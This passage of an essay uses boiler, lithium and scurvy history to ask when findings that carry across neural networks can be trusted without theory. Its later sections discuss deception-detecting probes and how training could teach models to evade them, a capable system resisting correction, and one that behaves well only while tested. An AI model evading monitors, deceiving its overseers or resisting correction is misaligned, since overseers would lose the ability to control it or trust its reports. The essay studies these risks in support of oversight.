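Crews had noticed that boilers tended to explode when the water in them was low, but they did not know why. The pump that fed the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. As the water fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened it. A popular theory was that the water split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen exploded. Between 1831 and 1836, a team from the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested such ideas, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry. They ruled out the hydrogen theory and showed that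 a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, and few boatmen knew of it before a government report summarised it in 1849.

River travel was becoming safer anyway. Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures average about 20 explosions per billion person-miles in 1831–38, 9 in 1845–52 and 2 in 1853–60. Mechanics produced much of the early improvement through small changes, such as adding a separate pump that kept working while the boat was docked. An 1838 law had no detectable effect. It required inspections but set no standard for them, and the inspectors lived on fees from boat owners.

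A much stricter law in 1852 required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. From 1853 to 1860, about 63 per cent fewer explosions occurred than the earlier trend predicted. Langlois and colleagues found no significant drop when they tried 1848 or 1850 as the turning point, which suggests that the law caused much of the fall. They also suggest that government research may have saved more lives than regulation, but they did not measure the effect of the research.

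The water test works without a theory of why boilers weaken. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails the test leaks or splits instead of exploding. The inspector learns that the boiler is weak without needing to know why. A pass applies only to the boiler's condition that day and to pressures below the test pressure.

Boilers elsewhere were still dangerous, and pressures were rising. According to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a typical engine ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) reported 170 explosions in the United States in 1880, which killed 259 people. More than 2,000 boilers exploded over the next ten years, when the country had at most about 100,000 in service, an average of at least one in 500 each year. In 1905 an explosion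 at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and injured 117. Engineers then wrote a national code for building boilers, first published in 1914, despite opposition from some manufacturers and railway managers. ASME, which publishes the code and so is not a neutral judge, calls the later safety record outstanding.

Leveson draws a more pessimistic lesson in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). She argues that safety devices failed until engineers understood what happened inside a boiler, which was well after the middle of the century. The riverboat figures don't fit this claim well, because explosions became much rarer before then. She also points out that engineers had learned a lot about thermodynamics while knowing little about corrosion or the causes of explosions. They could use Carnot's theory to calculate how much work an engine could do,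 but not to predict when its boiler would burst. A theory of convergence could likewise explain why networks are similar without helping anyone predict when a monitor will fail.

### Lithium

Doctors use lithium to treat mania and to prevent further episodes of bipolar disorder, in which people have periods of mania and depression. According to Belmaker's *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* (2025), decades of biochemical research have not produced a proven explanation of how lithium works.

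The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that ten manic patients had improved on lithium. His reasons for trying it were wrong. He thought a substance in the body caused mania, and while looking for it he injected guinea pigs with lithium salts, which seemed to calm them. In *The Rise of a Legend*, Fountoulakis (2025) thinks the animals were probably showing early signs of poisoning. Cade's first patient died of lithium poisoning in May 1950, and Cade stopped using the drug. Lithium had also killed people with heart disease who took it as a substitute for table salt.

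Measuring lithium in the blood made the drug usable. Edward Trautner and Charles Noack, also in Australia, used a new instrument to measure it in their patients, and lowered or stopped the dose when signs of poisoning appeared. They treated 100 patients and none died. Today doctors aim for 0.5 to 1.0 milliequivalents per litre of blood, measured 10 to 14 hours after the last dose, according to *Clinical use of lithium salts* (Tondo, Alda and colleagues, 2019). A toxic dose is only about three times an effective one.

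Evidence that lithium worked took longer to collect. The Danish researcher Mogens Schou published a trial in 1954 that assigned some patients by coin flip, and a properly blinded trial of long-term treatment followed in 1970. Between the two trials, critics at the Maudsley Hospital in London called it a myth that lithium prevented episodes. Fountoulakis thinks their objections to the early methods were probably right, although later trials confirmed the benefit.

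Safe use of lithium still depends on watching for problems that the early trials were too short to find. Tondo and colleagues report that among patients aged 55 or over who had taken lithium for at least 15 years, about 30 per cent had at least one abnormal kidney test, though ageing accounts for some of this. They recommend checking the kidneys and thyroid once or twice a year. Schou found that blood levels of lithium did not correlate strongly with signs of poisoning, so doctors have to watch for those signs as well as measure the levels.

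### Scurvy and the switch to limes

Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, once killed huge numbers of sailors. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tested six treatments on twelve men with scurvy, two men per treatment. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered best, and one was fit for duty within six days. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice regularly in 1795. *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* (Chick, 1953) reports that the navy's hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810.

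Many people thought the acid in citrus juice cured scurvy. *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* (1800) reported that crystals of citric acid worked as well as fresh fruit. Citric acid is not vitamin C, so something else, such as fresh food, probably cured Trotter's patients. Lind's earlier trial was evidence that acidity in general was not the cure, because the four of his twelve men who received vinegar or dilute sulphuric acid did worse than the two who ate fruit.

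Around 1860 the Navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from the West Indies, where Britain had plantations. According to the blog Idle Words (2010), the change looked harmless because people used the name "lime juice" for both and believed that acid prevented scurvy. Limes were more acidic, so they seemed likely to work even better. But *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was useless.

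Few people noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and scurvy can take four to eight months to appear. In 1875 an Arctic expedition with plenty of lime juice suffered badly from scurvy within months, and an official inquiry could not explain it. An expedition that left in 1850 with lemon juice had stayed mostly healthy for two years in similar conditions.

Doctors then adopted a theory that made things worse. On an Arctic expedition in the 1890s, men who ate fresh bear meat without lime juice stayed well, while shipmates who ate preserved meat and took lime juice every day got scurvy. Some doctors concluded that tainted meat caused the disease. The theory fitted this evidence because fresh meat contains vitamin C and preserved meat usually does not. Robert Falcon Scott relied on the tainted-meat theory in Antarctica. For one long sledge journey, he had seal meat boiled repeatedly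 to make it lighter. According to Idle Words, the boiling destroyed all its vitamin C.

In 1907 two Norwegian researchers showed that guinea pigs could get scurvy, which let scientists compare foods in the laboratory. By 1918, about 14 years before anyone isolated vitamin C, scientists had measured the difference between limes and lemons. The Navy could therefore have avoided its mistake without a complete theory if it had had a way to test the new juice before relying on it.

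### When use without a theory was safe

The three histories suggest five conditions:

- **The same conditions as in the tests.** Lemon juice was a proven cure, but lime juice only resembled it. Experience with boilers at 30 pounds per square inch did not show that they were safe at 80.
- **Quick, visible feedback.** Everyone knows when a boiler explodes. The Navy's mistake lasted because scurvy was slow to appear and most voyages were short.
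- **Survivable failures.** A burst boiler was often fatal to people nearby, but the survivors elsewhere could change their designs. "Survivable" here means that society could recover and learn, and the victims paid for much of the learning.
- **A margin for error.** Inspectors tested boilers to one and a half times their working pressure. A lemon ration four times the minimum would have protected sailors even after a switch to fresh lime juice, though no margin could have made up for preserved juice with no measurable potency.
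- **Nothing optimising against the pattern.** Corrosion doesn't look for the places that an inspector forgot to check. People sometimes do, and the 1852 law required a safety valve in a locked case so that crews could not tamper with it.

Meeting one condition well can partly make up for meeting another poorly. Lithium's effective dose is close to its toxic dose, for example, but a blood test can detect a rising level before it does serious harm. Three cases can't show that these conditions are sufficient, and a historian who studied different cases might add more conditions. Checking convergence against them is still more useful than asking whether the older practices had a theory.

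### Using convergence to guide research

Convergence is safest to use as a source of hypotheses. A researcher who finds something in one network can predict that another network has it too, then check. If the prediction is wrong, the researcher has lost some time but found a case where convergence fails.

Using convergence before there is a theory of it has already worked. The shapes that Karkada and colleagues predicted in 2026 for simple word embeddings largely appeared in large language models too. In Edamadaka and colleagues' 2025 comparison, an accurate model that had little in common with the other good models did worse than one of them on broader tests. A research group with limited time could use such a mismatch to decide which model to test next.

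Relying on convergence has also failed, and the researchers found out immediately. When Usama and Chang took a classifier that predicted whether one language model's answers were right and applied it to other models, it did only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome.

Medical researchers have long disagreed about how far evidence for one drug applies to similar drugs. The epilepsy drug carbamazepine has only limited trial evidence in bipolar disorder, but a large trial supported its close chemical relative oxcarbazepine. Belmaker counts that trial as evidence for carbamazepine too, while other researchers want separate proof for every compound. His view is reasonable if the two drugs share whatever makes them work. Lemons and limes are also close relatives, but their resemblance misled the Navy because they differ in vitamin C content. Similarly, a high similarity score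 between two networks doesn't show whether they are alike in the way that matters, so it is a reason to run the experiment on the second network rather than skip it.

Relying on convergence is riskier when researchers can't check whether findings from one model hold in another. Outsiders often study small, openly available models because companies keep their most capable ones private. If a company then cites those studies as evidence that its own system is safe, it is assuming without a test that the findings carry over.

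### Carrying a probe to another model

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal representations. Building one takes labelled examples, so developers would like to reuse it on the next model. An unmodified probe will often fail there, as the redshift formula did when Duraphe and colleagues moved it between telescopes, so engineers usually need to fit a translation between the two models' representations first.

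The linear maps that Gorbett and Jana fitted between language models in 2026 are a good test of whether convergence can be used safely before there is a theory of it. When they fitted the map on text from the same task, the largest drop in accuracy across 16 combinations of task and models was 5.8 percentage points.

They also tested whether a classifier that read translated representations could still be used to detect text unlike its training data. The classifier sorted questions by type, and the unfamiliar texts were news stories. A classifier usually favours one category strongly on familiar text and less strongly on unfamiliar text, so its confidence can act as a warning. The warning score below is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text is rated less familiar than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

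| Representations from | Classifier built for | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Original warning score | Warning score after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | OpenAI | 0.4 | 0.738 | 0.916 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.4 | 0.921 | 0.940 |
| Cohere | OpenAI | 2.0 | 0.954 | 0.802 |
| Gemini | Cohere | 5.8 | 0.921 | 0.766 |

In the third row, accuracy fell by only two points, but the warning became much less reliable. An engineer who checked only accuracy would have missed this. On the other three tasks, the warning score never changed by more than about 0.05, so large losses were not typical. Some of the variation may also be unrelated to translation, since the two OpenAI rows start from the same model and task, yet their original warning scores were 0.738 and 0.954.

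The direction of translation matters too. The hybrid that read Qwen's final layer through Llama's output stage did almost as well as Qwen alone on exam questions. The reverse hybrid scored 48 per cent, compared with 58 for Llama alone. This is mildly encouraging for oversight, because developers would usually want to read a stronger new model with a tool built for a weaker old one. But the test measured exam answers and worked only at the end of the network. A translation could preserve the answers and still lose the information that distinguishes an honest mistake from a lie.

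A carried probe can therefore meet most of the conditions for safe use if developers retest it after every change, as they would a boiler. They would need labelled examples from the new model. If the probe catches all of 300 known cases of deception, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of cases of that kind. They should test its warning separately, and set its threshold low enough to catch borderline cases, even though this causes more false alarms. They also need evidence that doesn't depend on the same representations, such as checks of what the system did, just as doctors watch for symptoms as well as measuring lithium in the blood.

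None of this helps much if training rewards the new model for getting past the probe. The 300 test cases would then be examples of how models lied before that training. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the probe's results out of training, but they may still choose between candidate models by how rarely the probe flags each one, which also optimises against the probe, though more slowly. They would need to keep some tests that they use for neither training nor choosing between models.

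### Directing a capable system by a shared concept

The most ambitious use of convergence would be to find a human concept inside a highly capable system and make the system pursue it. For example, engineers might locate its representation of "what the user would approve of after careful thought" and make that the goal of its planning. Wentworth has called one version of this idea "retargeting the search". If it worked, people would not have to define the concept themselves.

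This use fails all five conditions, at least at present:

- The system would be more capable than any network in which researchers had measured convergence.
- A slightly wrong concept could produce good results for months or years, especially if the system was also good at making its results look good.
- Some failures might be impossible to reverse, because a system with control over money, computers or infrastructure could resist correction.
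- Nobody knows how similar two concepts must be before one can safely replace the other, so there is no margin to set.
- The system would be searching for plans that score highly on its own version of the concept, and would tend to find the cases where that version differs from the human one.

The switch to limes shows how the last problem could arise without ill intent. In ordinary examples, honest answers are usually also answers that people approve of, just as juice that cured scurvy was usually acidic. Engineers could therefore find a representation that fitted every example but corresponded to approval instead of honesty. A system told to maximise that representation would look for the most pleasing answers, much as the Navy ended up with a more acidic juice.

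We also have reason to doubt that every intelligent system will use the concepts people find natural. People have had essentially modern brains for many thousands of years, but nobody had a precise concept of entropy until the nineteenth century. A capable mind can do a great deal without a concept that later seems basic, and it could also have useful concepts that people lack.

It would be more defensible for developers to use a shared concept to steer a system only on limited tasks, where people can check the results and undo mistakes. Each increase in the system's freedom would need new tests, just as a boiler certified for one pressure needs another test before anyone raises it.

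### Should theory come first?

Alignment researchers disagree about what to do when they can't run tests. Altair (2025) favours theory in *Agent foundations*. Agent foundations is a mostly mathematical field that studies what any goal-directed system must be like, whatever it is made of. Altair argues that researchers can't experiment on very powerful agents because none exist yet, and that building one to find out would probably be fatal. Altair thinks existing models don't help either, because they don't show the relevant behaviour. Altair has never thought "what I need now is to run an experiment", and believes that people already have the information they need but do not yet understand it.

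Computer science is Altair's best example. Alan Turing worked out the limits of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and his proofs apply to every machine built since. Altair also points out that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and detonations mostly right.

The nuclear example supports theory less than it seems to. Before the first self-sustaining chain reaction, in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built a series of smaller piles that could not sustain one, and used them to measure how neutrons behaved. The team could then rely on theory for the dangerous step because these safer experiments had supplied its numbers. American designers later expected the Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it released about 15 million because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as almost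 inert.

A reader replying to Altair's essay argued that theories without experiments almost always go wrong. People remember the elegant mathematics that described the world and forget the much larger amount that did not. The reader also asked why anyone should trust a theory of agents that explains nothing about people or current AI models, the only even partly intelligent agents available to test it on. Computation might be unusually easy to define, and honesty or agency might be more like the many ideas that nobody has managed to formalise.

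Another reader answered that thought experiments and pure reasoning have produced some of science's most useful concepts, including information theory and Landauer's limit. Most experiments are forgotten too, so an approach that rarely succeeds can still be worthwhile if its successes are very valuable. The first reader replied that those ideas became reliable only after scientists checked them against experiments.

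The critic is right about most of science but goes too far in saying that Altair's approach has always failed. Turing did not need an experiment to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But he could not prove that real machines would match his definition closely enough for the result to matter. Similarly, mathematicians could prove what follows from the assumptions of a theory of convergence, but only measurements could show whether real networks satisfy them.

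Measurement is also limited, because it can only reveal failures that people are able to see. The doctors who blamed tainted meat for scurvy had plenty of observations, and the Navy had decades of good results with what it called lime juice. Altair's worry is strongest for a system that behaves well while people are testing it and differently once they can no longer intervene. No number of passed tests would rule this out, because such a system would pass the same tests as a good one.

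This makes combining theory and experiment more attractive than either side's approach, but only if each has a specific job. Theory can identify which tests matter, such as measuring a juice's effect on scurvy instead of its acidity. Experiments can eliminate theories before anyone relies heavily on them, as the Franklin Institute did with the hydrogen explanation. In 2017, Rahimi and Recht called for a similar combination of simple experiments and simple theorems. The combination still offers no safe way to direct a very capable system today. If neither theory nor tests can cover a particular use of convergence, developers can choose not to use it that way.

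### Facts that would change the balance

The most important unknown is probably how monitors fail as models improve. Researchers could build a probe for the weakest of a series of increasingly capable models, transfer it to each of the others, and test it on deception they had planted, so that they could check its results. If the probe got gradually worse, and its warning score fell before its accuracy did, developers would have time to react and the case for measurement would be stronger. If it worked almost perfectly up to some model and then failed without warning, more testing on weaker models would help little, and developers would need a theory that predicted the failure.

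Researchers should repeat the experiment with models trained to evade the probe, measuring how much training time evasion takes and how quickly that time falls as models improve. A probe might be good enough for some purposes if only an enormous search could defeat it, but not if ordinary training defeated it by accident.

Theorists could also strengthen their case by making predictions about current networks that someone else could check. For example, a theory might predict how similar two untested networks would be on a certain kind of input, and which change in training would make them diverge. Several correct predictions would justify trusting the theory somewhat beyond the cases the data cover. A theory that explained only known results would deserve about as much trust as the tainted-meat theory of scurvy did in 1900.

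The remaining question is how the system is deployed. If a company can limit what the system does, inspect its work and switch it off, it can tolerate failures and learn from them, and measurement with monitoring may be enough without a theory. Without those controls, the history of steam boilers is not reassuring, because engineers learned to make them safe only after thousands of explosions.
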